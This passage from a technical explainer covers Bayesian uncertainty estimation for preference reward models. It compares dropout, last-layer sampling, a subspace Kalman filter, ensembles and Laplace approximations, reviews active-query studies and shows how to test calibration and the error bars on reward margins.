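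This design suits a backbone that keeps changing. After each batch of 64 answers, the main head and the backbone take a training step, and then each of the 100 heads takes its own step with the backbone frozen. A last-layer Laplace approximation would have to recompute the features of every earlier reply before rebuilding H. The heads also become slightly outdated when the backbone changes, but the next training steps start to correct them.

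With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000. Only part of this saving comes from choosing informative pairs. Standard RLHF took all its replies from the original language model, while the new method updated the language model after every batch and added a small positive constant to each training signal to stop performance from collapsing later in training. A version with these two changes but randomly chosen pairs already performed much better than standard RLHF. The labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, not from people. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they extrapolate the curves well beyond the 200,000 training prompts to get this figure.

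### Dropout

Dropout, originally a way to prevent overfitting, switches off a random subset of a network's weights at each training step. If the developer leaves it on when making predictions, repeated passes give different rewards for the same input, and their spread can be used to measure uncertainty. The developer trains and updates only one model, but each prediction takes M passes.

The spread comes from the random switching and doesn't depend directly on how much data there is. Suppose dropout switches off each fitted weight 30% of the time and divides the remaining ones by 0.7 to keep the average unchanged. The weight on the correct name is then either 0 or 1.26, with a variance of 0.33. The fitted weight on the warning is already 0, so switching it off changes nothing and its variance is 0. A query loop that used these variances would never select a pair that differed only in the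 warning, even though the annotator has never answered a question about such a pair.

In this calculation, the variance is always 0.43 times the square of the fitted weight. More unanimous answers about the name would make the fitted weight larger and increase its variance, when they should reduce it. Training with dropout would change the fit somewhat, and a deep network behaves less simply than this two-weight model. But dropout was also the weakest of the methods in the experiments below, and there is little reason to prefer it to Laplace except that it takes almost no extra code.

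### Sampling the last layer

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior by moving through the space of weights one step at a time. It accepts or rejects each proposed move so that, over a long run, it spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. This decision uses only ratios of posterior densities, so the intractable constant p(answers) cancels. With enough steps, the samples reproduce the posterior's exact shape, including the skew that the Laplace approximation misses after a few unanimous answers.

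The number of sampling steps grows with the number of weights and how strongly they are correlated, so developers usually sample only the last layer. Each step requires at least one pass over all the stored feature differences. A new answer changes the posterior, so the chain has to run again, although it can start from where it stopped. Scoring pairs is quicker than sampling. With 100 draws and 4,096 features, computing a reply's reward under every draw takes about 400,000 multiply-adds, compared with about 8 million for the triangular solve in last-layer Laplace.

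Sampling is worth considering for a small reward head when answers are few or one-sided, because a Gaussian then fits the posterior poorly. With plenty of mixed answers, the posterior is close to Gaussian, and the Laplace approximation gives nearly the same result much faster.

### A Kalman filter in a subspace

A Kalman filter keeps a Gaussian estimate of a hidden quantity, such as an aircraft's position, and revises it after each noisy measurement without storing earlier ones. The extended Kalman filter handles measurements that depend nonlinearly on the hidden quantity by replacing that relationship with its tangent at the current estimate. Yutai Zhou and Erdem Biyik use this version to learn reward models in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their method, PreferenceEKF, treats the reward network's parameters as the hidden quantity and the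 annotator's answers as the measurements.

The covariance over all the parameters would be too large for a big network, so the method restricts them to a subspace:

θ = θ* + Az.

θ* is a fixed starting point, A has one column for each direction in which the parameters can move, and z is how far they move in each direction. To find θ* and A, the standard version trains the network for 420 steps on eight labelled comparisons. It discards the first 20 snapshots of the parameters and keeps every second one of the rest, which leaves 200. The columns of A are the main directions in which these snapshots differ, and θ* is the last snapshot. With 200 directions, the covariance of z has 40,000 entries. A network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters, so its full covariance would have 29 million entries.

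The subspace can include changes to every layer, unlike a last-layer approximation, so it can represent some uncertainty about features. The parameters are treated as known in every direction outside the subspace. Random directions are an alternative that needs no labelled comparisons at the start. In a test on one task with three runs, directions from training worked better when there were few of them, but random directions matched or beat them as the number grew.

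The update begins by treating the answer y, coded as 1 if option A wins and 0 otherwise, as the predicted win probability p plus Gaussian noise with variance V. Let μ and Σ be the current mean and covariance of z, and let j be the gradient of the margin with respect to z. Near μ,

win probability ≈ p + c j·(z − μ), with c = p(1 − p).

The Kalman filter then gives

μ_new = μ + c Σj (y − p) / (V + c²v),

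Σ_new = Σ − c² (Σj)(Σj)ᵀ / (V + c²v), with v = jᵀΣj.

These formulas are close to ones from the Laplace approximation. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), so the natural choice for V is c. Substituting V = c and dividing the top and bottom by c turns the covariance formula into

Σ_new = Σ − c (Σj)(Σj)ᵀ / (1 + cv),

which is exactly the rank-one update, with j in place of the feature difference. The formula for the mean becomes a single Newton step. With this choice of noise, the filter is a Laplace approximation that freezes the old curvature weights and never revisits an old answer.

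Zhou and Biyik instead set V to 0.07 for every comparison, which replaces the curvature weight c with c²/V. They also treat the win probabilities of A and B as two separate measurements with independent noise, so each answer counts twice and the weight becomes 2c²/V. One answer then adds a curvature of 1.79 instead of 0.25 at a tie, and 0.058 instead of 0.045 at a margin of 3.

One answer about the warning shows the difference. Starting from a prior variance of 1, the exact posterior variance is 0.83 and the rank-one update gives 0.80, but the filter with V = 0.07 gives 0.36. These settings were not meant for this example, because PreferenceEKF starts from a prior variance of 0.07 in each direction of its subspace. But the results show that the filter's error bars depend heavily on V, which the developer has to choose.

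The method makes two other changes to the basic update. It repeats the linearisation five times for each answer, moving closer to the new peak each time. It also adds 0.0001 to the variance in every direction before each update, so that old answers gradually lose influence. Over 60 answers this adds 0.006, or about 9% of the prior variance.

Performance is sensitive to all three noise settings. If the prior variance is large and V is small, the test results improve for a few answers and then steadily get worse. If the prior variance is small and V is large, the model barely learns. Adding much more than 0.0001 before each update stopped the model from learning, and adding much less made the calculations numerically unstable. This is a practical problem for a query loop, because finding good settings requires labelled comparisons, which the loop is meant to save.

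### Speed and query choice in 12 control tasks

Zhou and Biyik compared the filter with a full ensemble, dropout, Laplace over the whole network and last-layer sampling. Their 12 tasks came from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour for reinforcement learning, and involved simulated running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each method started with eight labelled comparisons and then made 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs of trajectory segments. A simulated annotator answered according to the true reward but made mistakes in roughly 5–15% of answers. Every method used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and was run on each task with 12 random seeds. The ensemble had five members, and the other methods used 100 draws.

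With actively chosen queries, the average run took 12.1 minutes for the filter, 354.6 for Laplace and 780.2 for last-layer sampling. The filter was about five times as fast as the ensemble. The Laplace time includes more than computing the Hessian, because that version also retrained the network on all the data after each answer, while the filter processed only the new answer. The Laplace runs averaged nearly six minutes per query, whereas a graphics card can factorise a 5,377 × 5,377 matrix, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ multiply-adds, in under a second. Laplace took 354.1 minutes with random queries, so scoring the candidates added almost no time.

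In a fairer comparison, the other methods were given fewer training steps to match the filter's computation. The ensemble, dropout and Laplace then failed to learn the preferences, while last-layer sampling still worked. So the retraining was necessary for those three methods as implemented. A last-layer Laplace approximation would have been informative to include, because it could have covered the same weights as the sampler without running a chain.

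The next table summarises how well each method learned, measured by the area under the curve of test log-likelihood against the number of answers, normalised for run length. A method scores well if it predicts preferences accurately from early on. The p-values come from one-sided bootstrap tests.

| Method | Gain from choosing queries | p-value | Filter's lead over this method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
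| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – | – |
| Full ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace, whole network | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.064 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 | < 0.001 |

Active query selection added only about 0.01 to the filter's score, less than it added for any other method except dropout, which gained nothing. The ensemble gained twelve times as much as the filter, and Laplace gained four times as much. The filter led Laplace by 0.21, so with randomly chosen comparisons it would still have beaten the actively querying Laplace method by about 0.20.

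Much of the filter's advantage seems to come from its starting point, since its test likelihood was often much higher than the other methods' before the first query. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the other methods overfit the eight initial comparisons, while the filter uses them mainly to construct its subspace. An early lead raises the area under the curve even if later queries add little, and it may also leave less for active selection to improve.

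The Laplace baseline may not show the approximation at its best, either. It centres a Gaussian on parameters fitted without the prior, and uses a prior precision of 1,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.03 for each parameter. The researchers report trying a range of noise settings for the filter but only this one prior precision for Laplace. Earlier results showed how much the prior can affect a neural Laplace approximation.

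Performance also depends on the number of models. In a separate scaling test with three runs, the filter's final log-likelihood was −0.22 with five draws, compared with −0.52 for an ensemble of five and −0.77 for dropout. Dropout did worse than predicting 50% for every pair, which would score −0.69. With 100 models, the ensemble improved to −0.31 and the filter scored −0.26. The ensemble's results fluctuated between sizes, but a large ensemble seems able to close most of the gap if the developer can train it.

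Information gain was the most useful acquisition function in these experiments. When the researchers used disagreement or predictive entropy instead, active selection no longer helped the filter or last-layer sampling. They write in an appendix that every method did better with active selection by information gain than with random selection, but the tests above don't support this for dropout, and the evidence for the filter is weak.

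On crowdsourced human preferences for the same tasks, no method predicted the answers well, and none did better with active queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik designed their method for a single annotator, and they think the crowd may have held several conflicting preferences, which a Gaussian can't represent because it has only one peak. The simulated robots also performed similarly after reinforcement learning with each method's reward model, even though the methods differed in likelihood.

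The filter was better calibrated than most of the alternatives. On one locomotion task with three runs, it had the lowest calibration error, and only the active ensemble had a better Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities). The filter also performed well on recordings from real robot arms, where the program always labelled a successful attempt as preferred to a failed one.

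These experiments are good evidence for filtering when the network is small, answers arrive one at a time, and storing or revisiting old data is inconvenient. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that it is unclear whether the method extends to language models. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, storing 200 directions would take 6.4 terabytes at four bytes per number. For adapters with 6 million weights, it would take a manageable 4.8 gigabytes, and Zhou and Biyik suggest adapter-based subspaces as future work.

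### Redundant questions in language-model data

Studies of language models tend to use ensembles of small heads, and their results depend at least as much on the rule for selecting pairs as on the quality of the posterior. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles with Laplace directly, but the three studies below do not include a Laplace posterior.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), Melo, Tigas and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks on fixed features from a 7-billion-parameter language model. The candidates were pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had already compared, so the experiment could use their answers. Selecting the pairs with the highest information gain was no better than selecting pairs at random. They note that Gleave and Irving (2022) found the same with an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models.

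Selecting pairs by information gain did no better than random selection because the batches were redundant. The pool held several pairs of summaries for most posts, and only about 70% of the posts in a typical batch were different from one another. Information gain still did no better with larger language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

The solution was to add a second score that favours posts unlike those already selected. It measures how far a post's features are from its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset, and subtracts a term that grows with the number of nearby posts already chosen. The program updates this score after every selection, while the ensemble's uncertainty stays fixed until the batch is complete. On the Reddit data, the combined rule needed 33% fewer labels than random selection, and the saving was about the same with the larger language models. On news summaries,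 which the models had not seen in training, it needed 68% fewer.

With a Laplace posterior, the program would also choose redundant pairs if it scored each one separately, but the rank-one update offers a simple remedy. There is no equally simple formula for how an ensemble's members would change, so Melo and colleagues had to measure diversity separately. They compute their diversity score from the posts alone, not the summaries. They warn that it could favour meaningless prompts if those are scattered widely across the feature space.

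### Measuring uncertainty with gradients

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a Laplace approximation. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons and treats that model as its own reward model. A reply's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current model and its probability under the original model.

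For each pair of replies, ActiveDPO subtracts the gradient of one reply's implicit reward from the gradient of the other's and measures the length of the difference in the metric of V⁻¹. V is the matrix that Das and colleagues used, with gradients in place of fixed features. It is therefore a Gauss-Newton matrix for the adapters with every curvature weight set to 1. ActiveDPO adds each chosen pair to V before picking the next, which discourages redundant batches.

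Adapter gradients are still too long to store for every candidate, so ActiveDPO multiplies them by a random matrix to shorten them to 8,192 numbers. Random projection approximately preserves lengths and angles. At this size, the typical error in a squared length is under 2%, and the matrix V takes 268 megabytes. Performance fell when Lin and colleagues used fewer dimensions and stopped improving when they used more. Most of the computation goes into the forward and backward passes through the language model, which ActiveDPO has to repeat for every candidate in each round.

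They also scale every gradient to length 1 to prevent a bias towards replies of a particular length. This improved results on long answers to questions but made little difference for summaries. The paper says in one place that the unscaled version favours short replies and in another that it favours long ones. Scaling also discards the size of the gradients, even though that size affects the variance in a true Laplace approximation.

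The ActiveDPO experiments used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and two datasets, with 50 of 3,000 pairs selected in each round. ActiveDPO generally produced replies with higher rewards than random selection or two earlier methods, though all the methods ended with similar rewards for Llama 2 7B on summaries. The comparison with one of the earlier methods, by Das and colleagues, isn't clean because that method kept the original replies while ActiveDPO generated new ones in each round. The same kind of reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final replies, so the results don't show whether people would prefer ActiveDPO's replies.

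### When uncertain pairs are poor training data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of selection rules. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote a reply. An ensemble of small heads on a frozen backbone estimated each reply's reward, and the standard deviation across the heads served as the uncertainty. A rule then selected two replies for a large language model to judge. The researchers used these comparisons to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model.

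The next table shows the improvement over the starting model. The fine-tuning score averages four tests, including mathematics and instruction following. RewardBench 2 is a standard test of reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant.

| How the rule selects two replies | Fine-tuned model | Reward model (RewardBench 2) |
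|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain win probability | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Best reply under each of two draws | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best under one draw, worst under another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Highest plausible win probability | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a small and a large Qwen 3 model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair gave worse fine-tuning data than choosing at random. For the reward model, it scored slightly higher than random, but the difference was just below the threshold. The best rules for both purposes selected for a large difference in quality between the two replies. Always pairing replies from the same two models, one much larger than the other, gave the highest fine-tuning score and needs neither uncertainty estimates nor a judge. That rule was poor for training reward models, probably because its replies lacked variety.

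This is compatible with the earlier point that an answer about a pair with a large margin provides little information. Information gain measures how much an answer reveals about the reward, whereas DPO also uses the selected replies as examples to imitate and avoid. A strong reply paired with a weak one gives a clear direction for training, even if the winner was predictable. Two excellent replies may be more informative about the reward and still make a worse training example. A more accurate posterior wouldn't fix this, because the acquisition function would still select pairs for what they reveal about the reward rather than for their usefulness in training.

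The test may also underestimate how useful uncertainty can be for reward modelling. Like *RewardUQ*, it combines separate bounds on each reply's reward, which can make the range of win probabilities too wide. The ensemble could instead subtract one reward from the other within each head and take the standard deviation of these differences across heads. With 30 replies from very different models, this could change which pair has the most uncertain winner.

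## Testing the uncertainty and recognising its failures

A developer can test a reward posterior on comparisons that annotators have answered but that were held out of the fit. These should be a random sample, because comparisons picked by an acquisition function over-represent uncertain pairs. Four checks are worth running, in this order: the likelihood of the held-out answers, calibration, the variance on unfamiliar inputs, and a control experiment with random queries. A posterior that passes the first two can still lead to poor queries.

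### Held-out likelihood

The held-out log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the win probability that the model gave to the reply the annotator chose. Predicting 50% for every pair scores −0.69. A prediction of 95% scores −0.05 if it is right and −3.00 if it is wrong, so a few confident mistakes can cancel many good predictions. Noisy answers also limit the best score a model can expect. If annotators pick the better reply 75% of the time on every pair, the true reward scores −0.56 on average.

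It helps to compute the score both with the win probability averaged over the posterior and with the MAP estimate alone. If averaging lowers the score, the variances may be too large or the Gaussian may fit badly. In the earlier example with three unanimous answers and λ = 0.1, averaging over the Laplace posterior lowers the expected score for another such comparison from −0.342 to −0.351. Detecting a difference that small takes thousands of held-out comparisons.

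### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if replies with a predicted win probability of 70% win about 70% of the time. To measure this, the developer groups the predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = ∑ (bin size / n) × |observed frequency − average prediction|.

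The next table shows an example with 100 held-out comparisons, binned by the predicted probability for the favoured reply.

| Predicted probability | Comparisons | Average prediction | Favoured reply won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40 | 55% | 22 (55%) | 0 |
| 60–80% | 40 | 70% | 26 (65%) | 0.05 |
| 80–100% | 20 | 90% | 15 (75%) | 0.15 |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.05. This looks like overconfidence, but 100 comparisons are too few to be sure. With these bins, random variation alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 0.06. With 10,000 comparisons, that error would fall to about 0.006, so an error of 0.05 would be a real problem.

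Preference datasets usually list the chosen reply first, which can make the calibration calculation meaningless. If the code always predicts the probability that the first reply wins, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* avoids this by including every comparison twice, once in each order with the opposite label. Binning by the favoured reply, as in the table, also avoids the problem.

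A model that has learned nothing and predicts 50% for every pair has zero calibration error on a test set where the first response wins half the time. Its average log-likelihood of −0.69 shows that it does no better than random guessing. *RewardUQ* also measures the calibration of upper and lower bounds on the win probability, counting an error when the observed frequency falls outside them. Bounds of 0% and 100% would get a perfect score, so a second measure is needed that rewards narrow bounds.

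### Variance on unfamiliar inputs

The margin variance should be larger for pairs unlike those in the training data. In the two-feature example, after three comparisons about the name, the variance is 0.617 for another name pair and 1 for a warning pair. For a real reward model, the developer can compare the variance on held-out pairs from the training source with the variance on pairs from another source, such as news summaries for a model trained on summaries of Reddit posts.

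The variance v can be misleading because it also depends on the length of the feature difference x. Doubling x multiplies v by four, even if the annotator has answered many questions about that direction. Dividing v by its value under the prior, ‖x‖²/λ, removes the dependence on length. The ratio is 0.617 for both x = (1, 0) and x = (2, 0), and 1 for the warning pair, about which the data contain no information.

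In their best-of-n experiment, Yang and colleagues checked whether the uncertainty penalty from Laplace-LoRA grows as the selected replies become less typical of the language model that wrote them. This shift increases with n and is usually measured by ln n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 8.4 nats at n = 12,500. The penalty grew with the shift, which Yang and colleagues consider a promising sign that the variance responds to unfamiliar replies. The evidence would be stronger if they had divided the variance by the prior variance, because replies with extreme rewards may also have longer gradients.

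### A control with random queries

The most direct test of a query loop is to run it again with random queries. Both runs need the same starting data, candidate pool, number of labels and training procedure, and the developer should repeat them with several random seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between the averages of five runs of each version has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A true advantage of one point would be too small to distinguish reliably from noise. Reducing the standard error to half a point, so that this advantage equals two standard errors, would take about 32 runs of each version.

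Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, compared active selection with random selection on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models with 417 million parameters each. To choose each comparison to label, they drew 16 at random and took the one with the highest score, until they had 4,096 labels. They scored comparisons by how close the prediction was to 50%, by the variance in win probability across the ensemble, or by a form of Thompson sampling. None of these methods was significantly better than random selection over five seeds.

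The experiment had limited room to show an advantage because a model of this size reached only 62% accuracy when trained on all 92,858 comparisons. Gleave and Irving also point out that the pool contained only existing pairs of summaries and that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar control for DPO on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random selection with the same number of labels, and each round took about 20 times as long. The only active rule tested chose prompts with varied replies and then pairs with a large difference in implicit reward. This rule uses no posterior and favours predictable answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about Laplace methods. The longer rounds do show why a control should report computing time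 as well as the number of labels.

Active selection did help in one fragile case. When Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness data with a safety reward model as the judge, random selection reduced accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. With a weaker judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons with their starting versions but lost more than 10 points on the benchmarks. Measuring only the judge's preferences would have made those runs look successful.

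### Why calibration is not enough

Gleave and Irving's win probabilities were well calibrated, but using uncertainty to choose queries brought no improvement. Calibration tests the total uncertainty in an answer, not the epistemic part that matters for choosing queries. Gleave and Irving suspect that label noise varied greatly between pairs and was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty.

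Calibration can miss the difference between the two 50% predictions compared earlier, one for a pair with no relevant data and the other for a pair with 1,000 evenly split answers. Both can be calibrated, but only the first pair is worth asking about. Two answers to the same pair can distinguish these cases. If p is the win probability, the answers agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), which averages 64% over the posterior for the first pair and 50% for the second. A developer could therefore collect repeated answers and score them jointly. Zhou and Biyik leave tests of joint predictions to future work in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

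Gleave and Irving tested the epistemic part differently. They trained one model on all the human labels and treated its win probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and checked whether each ensemble's variance was higher where its predictions were further from the truth. The rank correlation between variance and error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. They think the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. A Laplace approximation around a single fit may have the same problem, and a developer can test it with the same procedure.

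Calibration error is also an average over many pairs, while an acquisition function picks the most extreme ones. Suppose the variance is accurate for 99.9% of 150,000 candidate pairs and ten times too large for the other 150. Those 150 would barely affect the calibration error, but a loop with 60 queries might choose all 60 from them.

Even when the variances are accurate, asking about the pair with the most uncertain margin may not be useful, because it may already be clear which option wins. Zhao and Jun use this argument to support their greedy rule. Conversely, dividing every variance by ten would make accurate error bars too narrow, but the same pair would still have the largest variance.

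### *RewardUQ*'s comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, is the broadest comparison of reward uncertainty that includes a Laplace approximation. It compares an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian linear head, which is a last-layer Laplace approximation. It initialises these from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter ensemble and dropout take more computation, so *RewardUQ* tests them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

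Each method was trained separately on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 dataset (273,000). The resulting models were tested on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two replies don't overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors:

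score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of those that are confident. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and makes 4 confident errors. Its score is 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. At this accuracy, one confident error cancels the benefit of about 2.3 confident correct predictions.

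The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on UltraFeedback. Initialisation and model size mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods with frozen features did much better with Skywork models than with ordinary Qwen3 models, where they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout. Larger models gave diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The calibration error was usually below 0.10 for every method, so calibration alone would barely have distinguished them.

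These results are encouraging for last-layer Laplace, with some reservations. The Skywork models' advantage comes from 26 million earlier comparisons, which a developer starting a new task may not have. The intervals extended 0.5 standard deviations either side of the mean for the Bayesian head, but 2 for dropout and the ensemble of heads. More predictions count as confident when the intervals are narrower, so the ranking depends partly on these multipliers, which the listed parameter searches don't include. The Bayesian head also used the unweighted Hessian. The experiments left out query loops by design, so the ranking doesn't show which method would choose the best questions.

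### Matching the prior to the loss

*RewardUQ*'s formulas for the Bayesian head contain the mismatch between prior and loss described earlier. With n comparisons, minimising the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², as in equation 14, is the same as minimising the total loss plus (nλ/2)‖w‖². The summed Hessian in equation 15 should therefore add nλI instead of λI.

For the three comparisons about the name, fitting with λ = 1 and the average loss gives the name a weight of 0.401. The matching prior precision is 3, which gives variances of 0.27 for the name and 0.33 for the warning. Adding I instead of 3I gives variances of 0.58 and 1, which are two to three times too large for this fit.

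The error grows with the dataset. For UltraFeedback's 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, one of the values the researchers tried, the fit implies a prior precision of 620, but the Hessian uses 0.01. This mismatch makes the standard deviation about 250 times too large in directions without data, but changes the variance by only 6% in a direction where the data add a curvature of 10,000. Leaving out the curvature weights makes the variance too small where the data dominate, so no single multiplier for the intervals can correct both errors.

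A test at the fitted weights can catch the mismatch. The gradient of the total loss, plus the product of the weights and the prior precision used in the Hessian, should be close to zero. In the example, a precision of 3 gives a sum of zero, while a precision of 1 gives −0.80. A sum far from zero can also mean that training stopped early. Dividing the whole Hessian by n is a different mistake, which makes every variance n times too large.

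### Separate intervals for two rewards

*RewardUQ* tests whether a prediction is confident by comparing two separate reward intervals, which ignores the correlation between the rewards. As in the earlier example with two warnings, uncertainty about a shared feature widens both intervals even though it cancels out of the margin between the rewards.

Two versions of the name comparison use the posterior from the three original answers (λ = 1 and the total loss). In one version both replies include a warning, and in the other neither does. The feature difference is (1, 0) in both versions, so the margin is the same. The intervals below use *RewardUQ*'s multiplier of 0.5.

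| | Both replies warn | Neither reply warns |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the reply with the correct name | 0.24 to 1.52 | 0.49 to 1.27 |
| Reward of the reply with the wrong name | −0.50 to 0.50 | 0 to 0 |
| Do the intervals overlap? | Yes | No |
| Margin | 0.49 to 1.27 | 0.49 to 1.27 |

The overlap test labels the first prediction unconfident and the second confident, although both pairs test the same weight. A query loop that added the two standard deviations would rate the first pair 2.9 times as uncertain as the second. It would favour pairs that share uncertain features, even though their answers contain no information about those features. Replies to the same prompt usually have a lot in common, so this could affect many real pairs.

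Adding the two rewards' standard deviations can never make the margin's interval too narrow. Some code adds their variances, as if the rewards were independent. This can make the interval too narrow or too wide, just as ignoring the covariance between the weights could after the PRISM answer. Measuring the uncertainty of the margin itself avoids this error, using xᵀH⁻¹x for a Laplace posterior or the reward differences computed within each member for an ensemble.

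### Failures, symptoms and remedies

Frozen features can represent different replies as nearly identical. The fitted margin between them and its variance are then both near zero, even when annotators consistently prefer one reply. The easiest way to find such pairs is to read the held-out comparisons with the smallest variances and check how often the model gets them wrong. To fix this, the developer can start from a model already trained to predict rewards, extend the Laplace approximation to adapters, or retrain the features.

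When a reward model is overconfident, the observed frequencies in the calibration table are closer to 50% than the predictions. If the pattern in the earlier table held up with more data, the top bin's prediction should have been 75% instead of 90%. Halving every margin would fix that bin exactly, but it would lower the middle bin's prediction from 70% to 60%, when the observed frequency was 65%. A single scaling factor is therefore a compromise, and it doesn't add uncertainty specifically where inputs are unfamiliar. Averaging over the posterior can do that, but lowering 90% to 75% would take a margin variance of about 7.6. If the computed variances are much smaller, the developer should check the prior and consider including more layers in the Laplace approximation.

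The evidence on how model size affects calibration is mixed. *RewardUQ* links larger models to more overconfidence, while Gleave and Irving found that calibration improved as models grew from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A developer should therefore repeat the calibration check after changing the base model.

A prior precision that is too high makes the variance small everywhere, and new answers barely reduce it. Zhou and Biyik's Laplace baseline used a precision of 1,000. If every comparison had a gradient of length 1 in the same direction, all 68 answers in a run would lower the variance in that direction by less than 2%. Real gradients may be much longer, so it is useful to check the ratio of posterior to prior variance for pairs like those already answered. If the precision is too low, averaging pulls predictions too far towards 50%, and the loop tends to choose pairs with unusually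 large feature differences. Both problems can be addressed by refitting the weights with precisions that differ by factors of ten and comparing the held-out likelihoods.

Disagreement between annotators is harder to fix. Suppose half of them prefer one reply with a margin of 3, and the other half prefer the other reply just as strongly. Each annotator's answers are 95% predictable, but the pooled answers split evenly. With enough data, the posterior becomes a narrow Gaussian around a margin of zero, which describes none of the annotators. The pooled predictions can still be perfectly calibrated, so measuring calibration error won't detect this mismatch.

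The symptom is that answers to the same pair depend on who gives them. In this example, separate rewards for the two groups would raise the log-likelihood from −0.69 to −0.19. One Gaussian can't represent two groups, and a more flexible posterior over a single reward wouldn't solve the problem. For a linear reward, even the exact posterior has only one peak, near the compromise. Zhou and Biyik suggest particle filters, which can represent several peaks, but the model would still need to allow different rewards for different annotators. The developer should record who gave each answer and fit a separate reward, with its own posterior, for each annotator or group.
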